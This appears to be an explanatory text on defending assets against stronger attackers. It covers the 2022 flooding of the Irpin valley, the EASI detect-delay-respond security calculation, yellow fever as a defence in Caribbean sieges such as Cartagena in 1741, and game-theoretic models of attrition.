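Gales and poor visibility prevented firing for days, so the attack could not have resumed the next morning in any case. By 22 March de Robeck had come to agree with the army commander, Sir Ian Hamilton, that even if warships got through, supply ships could not follow unless troops held the Gallipoli peninsula beside the strait. The Allies landed there on 25 April, 38 days after the naval attack, to attack the guns from the land side, as the British had done at Fort Montgomery. But the Ottomans had used the interval to reinforce and had enough men to contain the Allies. The last Allied troops left in January 1916.

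### The flooding of the Irpin valley, 2022

When Russian columns advanced on Kyiv from the north-west in February 2022, the main natural barrier was the Irpin, a river mostly 10 to 20 metres wide that an army can cross on pontoon bridges. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv* puts the Russian force on that side of the city at about 30,000. Under the Ukrainian plan, one badly understrength battalion was to hold a 22-kilometre front on the western approach, although other units and volunteers soon joined it.

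On 25 February a local businessman, whom the researchers call Andriy, talked his way into the command bunker and proposed flooding the valley. At Kozarovychi, where the Irpin meets a reservoir, a dam held back water several metres above the river. General Oleksandr Syrskyi agreed within minutes, and an army engineer blew a hole in the dam that afternoon. According to the British Army Review's *Kozarovychi Dam*, the team kept the hole small to save the pumps and the road, and to avoid suddenly flooding the villages on the flood plain.

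The water made the northern part of the river impassable even with pontoons, so the battalion could concentrate on the remaining crossing places. Further south, the river changed little because a closed sluice gate near the village of Chervone held the flood back. The Ukrainians took days to work out why the water was not arriving, and then failed to destroy the gate with tank and artillery fire.

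The Russians used the gap to lay a pontoon bridge north of the village of Moshchun on 5 March, and got a small force across before the Ukrainians destroyed it. The next day a Ukrainian drone spotted another bridge, with 200 to 300 vehicles waiting to use it. Every gun in range fired on the bridge and destroyed it, but again some Russians had already crossed. This went on for several days, until the Russians had enough men on the Kyiv side to launch a major attack on Moshchun on 11 March. Around 8 March, Ukrainian engineers had blown a larger hole in the dam, and the water began to overwhelm the sluice gate. By 23 March the river had flooded along its whole length.

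Where the flood was deepest, the Russians made only one attempt to bridge it, on 1 March, and artillery destroyed that bridge as well. Where there was no flood, the Ukrainians relied almost entirely on drones and guns to stop crossings, and the infantry at Moshchun suffered whenever a bridge was found too late. On 27 February, 14 Russian armoured vehicles had already driven over a small bridge at Moshchun that the Ukrainians had left standing and unguarded. Andriy told the British Army Review that there would have been no fighting at Moshchun if the sluice gate had been open. He had reason to favour his own plan, but the Russians' choice of crossing place supports him. The care that the engineers took over the first hole may therefore have weakened the defence.

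The Russians never broke through from the west, and by 2 April they had withdrawn. KZYX (2022), a local public radio station, reported that the flood worked. CEOBS's *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine*, from a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, more cautiously credits the flood with contributing to Kyiv's survival. The more cautious view seems right, because the Russians had many other problems. Most of their troops carried supplies for only three or four days, they had failed to fly reinforcements into Hostomel airport, and for three weeks they attacked the river in small, uncoordinated attempts. The flood probably helped most by confining them to a short stretch of riverbank while those problems grew.

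The defenders flooded their own land to do this. The UWEC Work Group, which tracks the war's environmental effects, reports that the water spread more than 20 kilometres upstream in the first month and a half and was up to two kilometres wide. CEOBS estimates that it covered 46 square kilometres at its peak and still covered 28 in mid-August. The water flooded about 70 houses in the village of Demydiv and spread sewage, fuel and heavy metals. International Business Times reported that it flooded about 60 of the village's 750 households and that the fighting had damaged or destroyed about 200. Later accounts agree that the Ukrainians breached the dam themselves, although that report blamed a Russian strike.

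Demydiv lay on the Russian side of the water and spent about a month under occupation, so its people suffered for a barrier that mainly protected Kyiv. Some thought the water had at least kept soldiers away from their homes, and one resident told Michigan Public (2022) that he did not regret the sacrifice. By that September, more than 300 bridges and overpasses across the country had been damaged or destroyed in the war, many by Ukrainian forces.

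Defenders often have to sacrifice their own property to create obstructions, as the Spanish did when they scuttled their ships at Cartagena in 1741. Obstructions can also remain a problem long after the fighting ends. The U.S. Army gives the example of Kuwait, where clearing mines took years after the war of 1990–91 because the Iraqi army had kept poor records of where it laid them. The Army tells its commanders to choose a less damaging way to stop the enemy if there is one, and lists destroying levees among the actions that can harm civilians for a long time.

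### Detect, delay and respond

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have turned the soldiers' rule into a calculation, which would apply equally to the doors and guards of a building full of AI computers. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a method from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The engineer estimates the chance of detecting an intruder at each point on the route, the time the intruder needs to get past each barrier, and the time the guards need to reach the intruder after an alarm. The method then gives the *probability of interruption*, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the guards arrive before the intruder has finished.

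The *response time* includes checking that the alarm is real, calling the guards, and getting them into position. The guards can stop the intruder only if this is shorter than the *delay time*, which is how much longer he needs once someone notices him. Any time he spent before then doesn't help them.

Suppose there are four barriers between the outer fence and the asset:

| Barrier | Minutes to pass it | Chance of noticing the intruder as he reaches it | Minutes he still needs at that moment |
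|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |

If the guards need 8 minutes, an alarm at any of the first three barriers gives them enough time. The intruder succeeds only if all three sensors miss him, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the guards stop him with probability 0.96. If they need 10 minutes, only the first two sensors can warn them early enough, and the probability of stopping him falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.80. At 12.5 minutes only the first sensor can, and the probability is 0.50. At 13 minutes or more, even an alarm at the first barrier comes too late, so the probability is zero however good the sensors are.

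In general, if *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of detection,

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

where *k* is the last barrier at which the intruder still needs longer than the response time. Security engineers call this the *critical detection point*. It is the third barrier when the guards need 8 minutes, but the first when they need 12.5.

The best sensor is on the last barrier, but it adds nothing in any of these three cases, because the intruder needs only five more minutes once it detects him and the guards are at least eight minutes away. If the guards could arrive in under five minutes, the sensor would raise the probability from 0.96 to 0.996. If they take longer, it might help them catch a thief on his way out, but a saboteur would already have finished.

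Defences work best when they detect an intruder early and delay him late. With a response time of 12.5 minutes, the defender could raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.90 by swapping the first and last sensors. This might be harder in practice, because wind and animals set off outdoor sensors more often. Alternatively, he could raise it to 0.96 by adding four minutes to the last barrier, because the extra delay would come after every alarm and the first three sensors would all count. Adding the same four minutes to the first barrier would leave the probability at 0.50, because an intruder first detected at the second barrier would already be past the added delay.

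Multiplying the chances of a miss assumes that the detections are independent, but a power cut, thick fog or a bribed guard in the alarm room could defeat all the sensors at once. If there is a 10% chance of that, the 0.96 chance of detection falls to about 0.86, and extra sensors with the same weakness can never raise it above 0.90. The alarm also has to reach the guards, so the textbook appendix *EASI Model* bases the probability of an alarm on both the chance of detection and the chance that the message gets through.

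The example also uses fixed times, but real times vary. If the guards take 6 minutes on half of all nights and 10 on the other half, they average 8 minutes, but the probability of interruption falls from 0.96 to 0.88. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, treat the intruder's delay statistically for this sort of reason. Tsvetkov simulates both the guards' response and the intruder's progress, and calculates how often the guards would be too late after the critical detection point.

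A better-equipped intruder can change the result much more. If his tools halve the time he needs at every barrier, he can finish in six and a half minutes, and guards who need eight never catch him. The probability drops from 0.96 to zero even though the sensors and guards are unchanged. He can also choose his route. The calculation covers only one route, so the engineer has to repeat it for the others and judge the site by the worst result.

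Engineers can test sensors, time people at barriers and hold exercises for the guards, but real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to show whether a site with a calculated probability of 0.96 would stop 96 intruders in 100. The calculation is therefore more reliable for comparing two layouts of the same site than for predicting the outcome of an attack.

Interruption also means only that the guards have arrived. To find the chance that they stop the attack, engineers multiply the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards win the fight. If they would win only half the time, 0.96 becomes 0.48. This step matters most to a defender far weaker than his attacker, because his guards may only be able to delay the intruders until stronger help arrives. The response time that matters is then how long the help takes. If it is 40 minutes away, the guards have to hold the intruders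 for more than 27 minutes on top of the 13 that the barriers provide, and even then an alarm at the first barrier may be the only one early enough.

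## Disease and the length of a siege

A garrison that can only delay an attacker depends on help arriving in time. Spain's Caribbean ports were months away from any relief army, but from the 1690s their defenders could hope yellow fever would weaken the besiegers instead. The disease killed thousands of newly arrived soldiers and did much less harm to local people.

### Differential immunity

*Differential immunity* means that the defenders are resistant to a local disease and newly arrived attackers are not. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carries the yellow fever virus from person to person. The illness is usually mild in children and often severe in adults, but survivors are immune for life. People mostly become immune by catching it in childhood, so most adults are immune in a town where the virus has circulated for a generation, while hardly anyone is in an army fresh from Britain.

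Immune people also protect those who are not immune. McNeill (1999) explains in *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires* that a patient can infect mosquitoes for only three to six days, and that a mosquito lives for only a few weeks. If most of the people mosquitoes bite are immune, the virus dies out. A few newcomers can therefore live fairly safely in a mostly immune town, but several thousand arriving together give the virus enough new hosts to spread.

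A Scottish soldier in Dutch service in Surinam in the 1770s wrote that none of the men who had been in the West Indies before had died, while he could remember only one of nearly 1,200 in the whole force who had escaped sickness. He was comparing deaths with illnesses, which exaggerates the contrast, but the newcomers certainly died in large numbers. Only about 200 of the 1,600 soldiers sent from the Netherlands lived to go home.

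McNeill also believes that people of West African descent inherited some resistance to yellow fever, even if they had never had the disease. This is less certain, because he infers it from death rates in past epidemics and concedes that medical researchers have found no mechanism for it.

### Walls and fever

The historian J. R. McNeill has made the best-known case that this difference shaped the politics of a whole region. In *Mosquito Empires*, he argues that a Spanish port had to hold out for about two months, after which yellow fever and malaria would destroy an army from a healthier climate. His earlier article put the time at three to six weeks. He presents this as a matter of probabilities, and admits that he plays down other causes to emphasize what is new in his argument.

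European engineers designed fortresses to hold out for six to eight weeks, long enough for a relief army to arrive, but no relief could cross the Atlantic that quickly. The French fortress of Louisbourg, in what is now Nova Scotia, fell after seven-week sieges in 1745 and 1758. McNeill, in *Yellow Fever Rampant and British Ambition Repulsed, 1690–1780*, concludes that expensive walls made sense in the Americas only where something else would stop the besieger within eight weeks, as fever could in the Caribbean.

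Spanish planners knew that newcomers died of the disease, although nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried it. The military engineer Silvestre Abarca expected disease to start weakening a besieger in the second week. In 1779 José de Gálvez, who headed the council that governed Spain's colonies, wrote that besides good garrisons and supplies, an enemy would meet "a climate so dangerous that it will weaken his forces".

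McNeill counts upwards of 50 attempts to invade tropical America after the English took Jamaica in 1655, and very few succeeded. This is weaker evidence that yellow fever protected the defenders than it seems, because defenders usually won sieges in Europe too. In a list he cites of 87 sieges between 1683 and 1815, defenders won 67 (77%). But many European garrisons could expect a relief army, so a fairer comparison is with distant fortresses that had neither relief nor yellow fever, such as Louisbourg and the European strongholds around the Indian Ocean. Besiegers often succeeded there, which supports McNeill, although the fortresses also differed in other ways.

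Fever gave much less protection against an attacker who didn't intend to stay. In April 1697 the French Baron de Pointis landed near Cartagena, in what is now Colombia, with about 5,000 men. By early May he controlled the city and had lost only 60 of them. Then the rains came, and yellow fever struck 800 of his men in less than a week and killed most of them. The fever stopped him from keeping the port, which remained Spanish, but he left with his loot on 24 May.

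### The race as a calculation

A siege in these conditions is a race between the attacker's progress and the loss of his men. Suppose he lands *N* men, needs *M* fit men to storm the place, and loses a fraction *r* of those still fit each week. After *t* weeks he has *N*(1 − *r*)ᵗ fit men, and he has too few once

*t* > ln(*N*/*M*) / −ln(1 − *r*)

A besieger who starts with 10,000 men and needs 4,000 for the assault has too few after about 9 weeks if he loses 10% of his remaining men to disease each week, and after about 4 weeks if he loses 20%. The defender wins if his walls and other obstacles take longer than that to overcome.

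Because the formula contains a logarithm, doubling the army less than doubles the time available. Landing 20,000 men instead of 10,000 extends the 9 weeks to about 15 and the 4 weeks to about 7. The additional 10,000 newcomers would probably also help the disease spread, which would raise *r*. Halving the weekly loss from 20% to 10% more than doubles the time available, so an attacker may gain more from clean water and fresh food than from more soldiers.

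Sickness also slows the siege, because soldiers have to dig the trenches and drag the guns. Suppose the siege works need 60,000 man-weeks of labour, which 10,000 healthy men could finish in six weeks. If 10% of the remaining healthy men fall sick each week, the work takes about nine and a half weeks and leaves only about 3,700 men, too few for the assault. If 20% fall sick each week, they never finish, because the army can supply only about 45,000 man-weeks before it wastes away.

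A constant weekly loss describes yellow fever poorly, however. An infected person falls ill after three to six days and can then infect mosquitoes, but a mosquito needs at least 12 days before it can pass the virus on. An outbreak therefore starts slowly and peaks six to eight weeks after the first infection. Suppose the attacker loses 2% of his men a week for five weeks and then 30% a week. He still has about 9,000 men after five weeks, but only about 3,100 after eight. Because the attacker loses only about a tenth of his men in the first five weeks, a defender gains little by holding out for four weeks instead of three, but far more from each week after the fifth.

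### Cartagena de Indias, 1741

The British attack on Cartagena in 1741 tested all these means together. A weak garrison held a narrow channel with forts, a chain and sunken ships, then fell back to a second line and faced an attacker running short of healthy men.

Britain had gone to war with Spain in 1739 over trade in the Caribbean and wanted to seize one of Spain's great ports there. Cartagena, one of these ports, was short of nearly everything, according to Serrano Álvarez's (2016) study of the Spanish preparations, *El éxito en la escasez* ("Success in scarcity"). At the end of 1737, Admiral Blas de Lezo and the city's governor could find only about 150 soldiers, 600 broken muskets and 90 cannon in very bad condition. Lezo repaired what he could and kept writing to Spain for more.

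Admiral Rodrigo de Torres reinforced Cartagena in October 1740 with a fleet and nearly 1,500 soldiers. By mid-December more than 500 of his sailors had died, and 10 or 12 more were dying each day. Cartagena could not feed or repair the fleet, and Torres sailed for Havana early in 1741. A French fleet that might have joined him went home. Serrano Álvarez thinks the two fleets, with a combined 42 large warships against 32 British ones, could have prevented the attack just by staying. That is plausible, but they would have needed food and healthy crews.

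This left Lezo with six ships. Serrano Álvarez's figures add up to about 2,700 defenders: 430 men of the local regiment, 787 soldiers from Spain, roughly 1,000 sailors and roughly 500 militiamen. The British brought between 27,000 and 30,000 men, of whom about 15,000 were sailors. They outnumbered the defenders by about ten to one overall, and by nearer five to one counting only the British soldiers, marines and colonial troops who might fight ashore.

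Large ships could enter the bay only through Bocachica, a channel about 800 metres wide and 11 kilometres south of the city. A wider entrance had silted up after two ships ran aground there around 1640. The fort of San Luis stood on the north side of Bocachica and the San José battery on the south. Two of the fort's walls were still unfinished. Lezo had stretched a chain across the channel in 1740, and four of his warships lay there as a barrier.

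Bocachica was a chokepoint for ships but not for soldiers, who could land on a beach north of the city and march south. The British general, Thomas Wentworth, wanted to do this, but Admiral Edward Vernon refused because his ships could not have supported the troops with their guns. The Spanish commanders also disagreed about the route. The viceroy, Sebastián de Eslava, expected an attack from the north, but Lezo guessed correctly that an admiral would prefer a plan built around ships, so his strongest position was where the British attacked. A different British commander could have made that position much less useful by landing in the north.

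The attack began on 13 March by the modern calendar (2 March by the one the British then used). Lezo kept small parties firing from batteries along the shore, and the British made their main landing only on 20 March. San Luis had a garrison of about 200, supported by the guns of the four ships. *Force Projection in the Time of Scurvy* (Chapman, 2023) describes how the British spent ten days building a battery of 20 heavy guns to break its walls. They had brought no mules, so men dragged everything into place by hand. The guns made a breach in four days, and on 5 April British troops stormed through it and drove the garrison out.

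The defenders had already planned to withdraw and keep fighting nearer the city. Lezo sank his ships in the narrow entrances to the harbour to slow the fleet. Greshko (2015) reports in *Did This Spanish Shipwreck Change the Course of History?* that the British eventually got in, and even tried to use one of Lezo's ships as a battering ram. Archaeologists have since found a Spanish warship in about five metres of water at Bocachica that may be the *San Felipe*, one of the ships Lezo sank. The next big landing came eleven days after San Luis fell, but it is unclear how much of this delay the wrecks caused.

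On 16 April the British landed on the mainland and drove back a Spanish force. The hilltop fort of San Felipe de Barajas, also called San Lázaro, was now the only strong position covering the landward side of the city. Lezo and Eslava had gathered about 500 men there. A suburb with three ditches lay between the fort and the city walls.

Wentworth's engineers had found high ground for a second battery, but sickness was leaving him short of labour, and he feared that the rains would bring deadly fevers before the guns were ready. He asked Admiral Vernon to bombard the fort from the sea, but Vernon did not. Wentworth then took Vernon's repeated advice to storm the fort.

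Two British brigades set out before dawn on 20 April from a position 1,200 yards away, with Spanish deserters as guides. A Spanish outpost raised the alarm. The guides lost their way, and one brigade attacked the wrong side of the fort. Spanish soldiers and sailors in the outer trenches pinned the attackers down until daylight, when the city's gunners could see them and opened fire. The trenches were obstacles covered by fire, much as the army manuals recommend. A Spanish counterattack then drove off the British, who had lost 683 killed and wounded.

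The generals wanted to go back to a regular siege and asked Vernon for men from the fleet. He refused, and the British began to leave for Jamaica on 8 May, 56 days after the attack started. The defenders had held them at Bocachica for 23 of those days, and another 15 had passed before the assault on San Felipe.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. Greshko writes that at least 5,000 British troops died. Chapman estimates 13,000 to 15,000 deaths in the army and the fleet over the whole two-year expedition, which went on to Cuba and Panama. In *Mosquito Empires*, McNeill writes that 22,000 of about 29,000 men were dead within a few months. All agree that disease killed far more men than the Spanish did, and McNeill estimates that about 650 died in combat at Cartagena.

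The highest figure is hard to reconcile with the army's records. Chapman reports that 1,617 soldiers died of disease in May, a mortality rate of 21.4%, which implies that about 7,500 were still on the rolls when the month began. The 185 who died in August were 3.5% of the force, which implies about 5,300. These numbers exclude sailors, and some of the records are missing, but they suggest that the army lost men over many months and was not destroyed at Cartagena.

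### Why the British failed

Vernon blamed the army, claiming in letters and pamphlets that Wentworth had wasted time on slow sieges until fever struck his troops. Most historians repeated this for more than two centuries. McNeill is less interested in whether Wentworth was slow, but he also treats the fever as decisive and believes that without it Britain would almost surely have taken the city.

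Chapman disputes this using the British musters, roll calls that officers took about once a month to pay the men. The musters used the old calendar, which ran 11 days behind the modern one used here. He thinks the soldiers were first exposed to infected mosquitoes when they entered San Luis on 5 April. The March muster, taken six days later, recorded 328 deaths outside battle and about twice as many men sick, which was too early for yellow fever to have caused much of this. Deaths rose slightly in the April muster and soared in the May one, which covered 12 May to 11 June, when the army was already leaving or gone. Chapman concludes that yellow fever was not yet an important cause of losses when Wentworth attacked San Felipe.

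The biology supports him on the timing. A soldier infected by a mosquito bite on 5 April could not have fallen ill before 8 April. A mosquito that then bit him could not have infected anyone else before 20 April, the day of the assault, and its victims would have fallen ill on 23 April at the earliest. Only men bitten by already infected mosquitoes could have been sick with yellow fever during the attack.

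The timing of the surge suggests that the army did not catch yellow fever in Jamaica, where the troops had spent weeks and the disease was also common. An outbreak that began in January should have peaked by March, but the surge came two months later. Chapman's date for the first exposure could be wrong by some days without changing the result much.

He blames the earlier sickness on bad management. The soldiers from Britain had spent two months in port aboard filthy ships and another three at sea, and 8% of them died on the way. They had dysentery from the ships and scurvy from a diet of salted meat and bread. During the voyage, one crew had put men dying of scurvy ashore on Dominica, where they recovered. The surgeons noted that lemons, limes and oranges grew there, but did not connect the fruit with the recovery. At Cartagena the soldiers worked in the heat on rationed water. When the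 navy found a spring, Vernon refilled the fleet's casks and sent none of the water to the army.

Chapman argues that these conditions also made the yellow fever deadlier. He expects an outbreak to kill about 7.5% of an exposed population, and the army lost nearly three times that share in May alone. This part of his case is weaker, because the 7.5% figure is a modern norm and he accepts that accounts from the time describe higher death rates. Many other expeditions to the Caribbean also lost a third or more of their men. Either they were all badly fed and filthy, which is possible, or yellow fever could kill far more than 7.5% of newcomers even without such conditions.

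Chapman and McNeill disagree less about the assault itself than their conclusions suggest. Answering an earlier version of the argument by the historian Julián de Zulueta, McNeill accepted that the epidemic became serious only after the failed assault, but said the British attacked rashly because Vernon dreaded an epidemic. Chapman also says that fear of tropical disease drove Wentworth's decision. On both accounts, the British abandoned a method that had just worked at San Luis because they believed they were running out of time.

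Historians still disagree about whether the British had time for another siege. Chapman thinks that better leaders would have persisted and taken Cartagena without losing more men than died in the withdrawal. If San Felipe had taken two weeks to breach, as San Luis did, it would have fallen around 4 May, when the epidemic was still building. The city might have surrendered after losing the fort. But if the suburb and the city walls had each taken another two weeks, the siege would have lasted until about 1 June, in the middle of the worst month. The British could therefore probably have taken San Felipe by a regular siege, but it is much less certain that they could have taken Cartagena.

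Serrano Álvarez gives more of the credit to Lezo, who understood that the British would lose more men to sickness and low morale with every day of resistance. On this view, holding an unfinished fort for three weeks was worthwhile even though everyone expected it to fall. This fits the calculation above. A quicker British success at Bocachica would have left Wentworth with more time and healthier men. Still, Lezo could not have planned on the feud between Vernon and Wentworth, which may have helped him as much as anything he did.

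Before the assault, fever probably harmed the British more by frightening their commanders than by killing their men. It then destroyed the army that might have tried again. In 1781, during the American War of Independence, Lord Cornwallis moved most of a British army inland from the Carolina coast, away from its supplies, to spare it another summer of fevers. McNeill thinks this helped lead to Cornwallis's surrender at Yorktown.

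### Havana, 1762

Havana held out longer than Cartagena but still fell. The Royal Collection Trust's *Havana, 1762* dates the siege from 6 June to 13 August, nearly ten weeks. That is longer than either of the periods after which McNeill would expect a besieger to fail, but he explains that the Spanish governor surrendered just as yellow fever took hold among the British.

The fever came too late to save Havana, but it killed or sickened most of the British force that took the city. A British return dated 13 August, the day of the surrender, and printed in the South Carolina Gazette that December, lists 657 sergeants, drummers and privates dead from causes other than wounds. By 18 October, according to the Navy Records Society's *The Siege and Capture of Havana 1762*, the British had lost 5,366 men, 4,708 of them to disease. If the two counts cover the same forces, about six in every seven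 disease deaths came after the surrender. McNeill calculates that soon after the conquest 41% of the men were dead, 37% were ill and only 21% were fit to fight.

Havana also had four times as many defenders as Cartagena, but it still fell, even though disease posed a similar threat. One count, in Military Wiki's *British expedition against Cuba*, gives 3,850 soldiers, 5,000 sailors and marines, and 2,800 militiamen. Estimates of the British army range from 12,000 to 16,000, so the two sides were fairly evenly matched on land, although the British fleet carried another 17,000 sailors.

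The British made much better use of their time at Havana. They found the heights of La Cabaña, which overlook the harbour and the city, almost undefended and captured them early. The navy sent sailors ashore to build and work batteries, which Vernon had refused to do at Cartagena. The army kept up the siege of El Morro, the main fort, and eventually dug a mine under it and stormed it. The army's commander, Lord Albemarle, also worried about sickness and water, but he asked for more men from Jamaica and North America and carried on. The success at Havana is the best evidence for Chapman's view that the British could have won at Cartagena by persisting, though their losses at Havana suggest that they would not have benefited from that victory for long.

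Spain lost Havana for less than a year, because Britain returned it in the 1763 peace treaty. The British garrison was dying of disease and might have been unable to resist a counterattack, but Spain had no army nearby to attempt one. A local force that had stayed out of the siege could have been very valuable in October 1762.

### Saint-Domingue, 1802–03

By 1802, formerly enslaved people under Toussaint Louverture controlled the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and their defense didn't rely on holding a port. Britain had already tried and failed to conquer the colony, losing about 50,000 men by McNeill's estimate, most of them to yellow fever. That year Napoleon sent an army under his brother-in-law to retake it. Over the next 11 months 40,000 Frenchmen died, and almost none of the first 25,000 returned. Another historian, cited by McNeill, puts the French losses at 54,000. A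 contingent of about 800 Swiss soldiers lost all but 11 men.

The French needed to occupy and govern the colony, not just capture its coastal towns, so they had to keep men there through the rainy months, when mosquitoes were most numerous. Every reinforcement brought more people without immunity. The defenders could give up ground and still be winning, as long as their army survived.

It is less clear how far they planned around the fever season. Toussaint said that the rainy season would rid them of their enemies. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, his lieutenant and successor, told his followers that the French would do well at first but soon fall ill and "die like flies". McNeill takes both remarks from C. L. R. James's history of the revolution, *The Black Jacobins*. They show that the two leaders expected disease to help them, as anyone who had watched the British occupation would.

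McNeill goes further and says that Toussaint knew he could let yellow fever destroy the French by refusing battle. This is quite likely, but a weaker army might have avoided battle even without the fever. The remarks do not show that Toussaint or Dessalines timed any particular operation by the season. It seems safest to conclude that they counted on the fever when they decided to keep fighting, and that it helped a strategy they had other reasons to choose.

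Spanish commanders in Mexico developed a more explicit plan for Veracruz, a port so unhealthy that half of the non-local troops stationed there died in the worst year, 1799. They decided that the best defence was to let an enemy land and occupy the town while their own army held the mountain passes on the road to Mexico City. The passes would have served as a chokepoint, keeping the attacker waiting in the fever zone below. But the merchants of Veracruz wanted soldiers to protect their property and were powerful enough to get them, and many soldiers from the healthy highlands died in the port without seeing combat.

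### The limits of disease as a defence

Yellow fever killed newcomers on either side, as Veracruz shows. New Spanish troops in the West Indies could expect to lose about a quarter of their number, mostly in the first few months. A Spanish fleet that reached the Caribbean in 1730 lost 2,200 men to the disease. The soldiers from Spain who defended Cartagena in 1741 had survived earlier outbreaks, so much of Spain's advantage over the British followed earlier losses of its own. A defender who sends for reinforcements at the last moment may gain no advantage in immunity, and a large enough group of newcomers could start an epidemic inside his own walls.

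The defender also cannot decide when an epidemic begins. Yellow fever first clearly struck the Caribbean in 1647 but disappeared for almost 40 years, probably because it had run out of people to infect. The mosquito that carries it needs warmth and standing water, so a dry spell or a late rainy season can give an attacker extra weeks. The rains were late when Pointis took Cartagena in 1697. A commander who expects an epidemic in the sixth week needs enough food, ammunition and men to last through the tenth, in case it comes late or not at all.

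Medicine has since removed most of this protection. Doctors learned to prevent scurvy with fresh fruit and vegetables, and around 1900 researchers showed that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and malaria. The United States then controlled mosquitoes to keep its troops alive in Cuba and Panama, which McNeill thinks helped it acquire a Caribbean empire where earlier powers had failed. A yellow fever vaccine has existed since 1936. Disease can still weaken an army that has poor food, dirty water or little medical care, but an attacker with money and time can prevent much of it.

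International law also prohibits using disease as a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans bacteriological warfare, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Yellow fever was already in their ports, so Spain's governors did not have to spread it. Their defense depended on walls that would hold until the disease reached the enemy and a garrison that had already survived it.

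## Attrition and the attacker's willingness to pay

Yellow fever killed newcomers and mostly spared the defenders, but other kinds of attrition hurt both sides. If both lose equal numbers of men, the smaller side runs out first. A garrison outnumbered five to one improves the force ratio only if it kills more than five attackers for each man it loses.

A weak defender who trades losses with a strong attacker needs the attacker to stop early. Attackers often do, either because the asset no longer seems worth the losses or because their government decides that it isn't. The defender has to outlast the attacker's willingness to accept losses, which may run out long before his resources do.

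### When attrition can favour the weaker side

Much depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is the attacker's cost of an attack divided by the defender's cost of meeting it. Walls, chokepoints and obstacles covered by fire raise this ratio. It falls when the defender can only counter a cheap weapon with an expensive one, as when interceptor missiles are fired at cheap drones.

The defender may also value the asset more than the attacker does. People defending their homes will usually endure more than a government that would like another port. But an attacker may want a place very badly, and a garrison of unpaid conscripts may hardly care who owns it.

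A besieger has to feed every man and horse every day, even when nobody is fighting. This helps the defender only if his own supplies arrive more easily. A town with an open harbour can often outlast an army that lives off the surrounding country, but a town that is completely cut off usually starves before the besieger does.

A defender who expects outside help needs to hold out only until it arrives, rather than outlast the attacker. He can therefore accept a higher rate of loss, but that rate will ruin him if the help never comes.

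### A break-even calculation

Suppose a defender values an asset at 100 and pays 5 a month to defend it. He can justify 20 months of defense before his spending exceeds the asset's value to him. An attacker who values the same asset at 300 and pays 30 a month can justify only 10 months. The defender can therefore outlast the attacker, even though the attacker values the asset three times as much.

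In general, let *V* be the value a side puts on the asset and *c* its monthly cost, with *D* for the defender and *A* for the attacker. The defender has the longer limit if

*V*ᴅ/*c*ᴅ > *V*ᴀ/*c*ᴀ, which is the same as *c*ᴀ/*c*ᴅ > *V*ᴀ/*V*ᴅ

So the cost-exchange ratio has to be larger than the ratio of the attacker's valuation to the defender's. Here it is 6, against a ratio of valuations of 3. Fairly small changes can remove the advantage:

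| Change to the example | Defender's limit (months) | Attacker's limit (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Attacker halves his monthly cost to 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacker values the asset at 600 | 20 | 20 |
| Defender's monthly cost doubles to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defender can raise only 40 in total | 8 | 10 |

The last row matters most to a small defender, who may run out of money or men however much they value the asset. By contrast, an automated attack that costs almost nothing to continue can go on almost indefinitely.

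These limits are budgets each side could sensibly set beforehand, but they do not predict when either will stop. After nine months the attacker in the first row has spent 270, which he cannot recover. If he believes he will succeed after two more months, he is weighing another 60 against a gain of 300, so it makes sense to continue even though his total spending will be 330. He may reason the same way two months later.

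### What game theory adds

The break-even calculation also differs from the *war of attrition*, a game theory model that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. In the model, two players want the same prize, both use up resources for as long as the contest lasts, and whoever quits first gets nothing back.

In such a contest, a planned stopping date is useless if the other side knows it. If the attacker knew that the garrison would surrender after eight months, he would wait slightly longer and win. The defender would have done better to surrender on the first day and avoid eight months of siege. If the defender knew that the attacker would leave after ten months, he would hold out until then, and the attacker should never have come. Sensible players will therefore fight a long contest only if neither knows when the other will stop.

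An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium here, each side has the same chance of quitting every month, and that chance makes the other side indifferent between staying and leaving. In the example, another month costs the defender 5, so he is indifferent if the attacker has a 5% chance of quitting that month, since 5% of 100 is 5. Another month costs the attacker 30, so he is indifferent if the defender has a 10% chance of quitting.

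The defender is then twice as likely as the attacker to quit in any given month, so he outlasts the attacker only about one time in three, even though his break-even limit is twice as long. The contest lasts just under seven months on average, and each side's average spending equals its expected winnings.

A real defender shouldn't plan around that one-in-three figure. It comes from an equilibrium in which each side's chance of quitting depends on the other side's costs, which is an odd account of how a general or a government decides. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the attacker leaves at once because he is sure the defender never will. In versions where each side is unsure how much the other values the prize, the players who value it most relative to their costs tend to stay longest, which is closer to common sense.

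A defender can benefit from the attacker's uncertainty about how long the garrison can hold out. An attacker who thinks the garrison has food for eight weeks has good reason to wait until the ninth, but some reason to reconsider if it is still firing in the twelfth. The defender can therefore gain by displaying full storehouses or by making it hard for himself to surrender. Both sides can also bluff.

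### Why powerful states abandon small wars

Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) tried to explain why France had left Indochina and Algeria, and why the United States was leaving Vietnam, although neither had lost militarily. The local forces could not invade France or the United States, so they could destroy only the stronger side's political ability to keep fighting, not its military ability.

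His explanation starts from unequal stakes. The war is total for the weaker side, which faces occupation, but limited for the stronger side, where it competes with everything else the government and public want. Deaths, taxes and conscription then become political problems. Voters and soldiers who would accept these burdens in a war for survival start to ask why they should accept them in this one, and they more readily question the morality of its methods. The dispute over the war becomes another problem, because it takes up time and goodwill that leaders need for other purposes.

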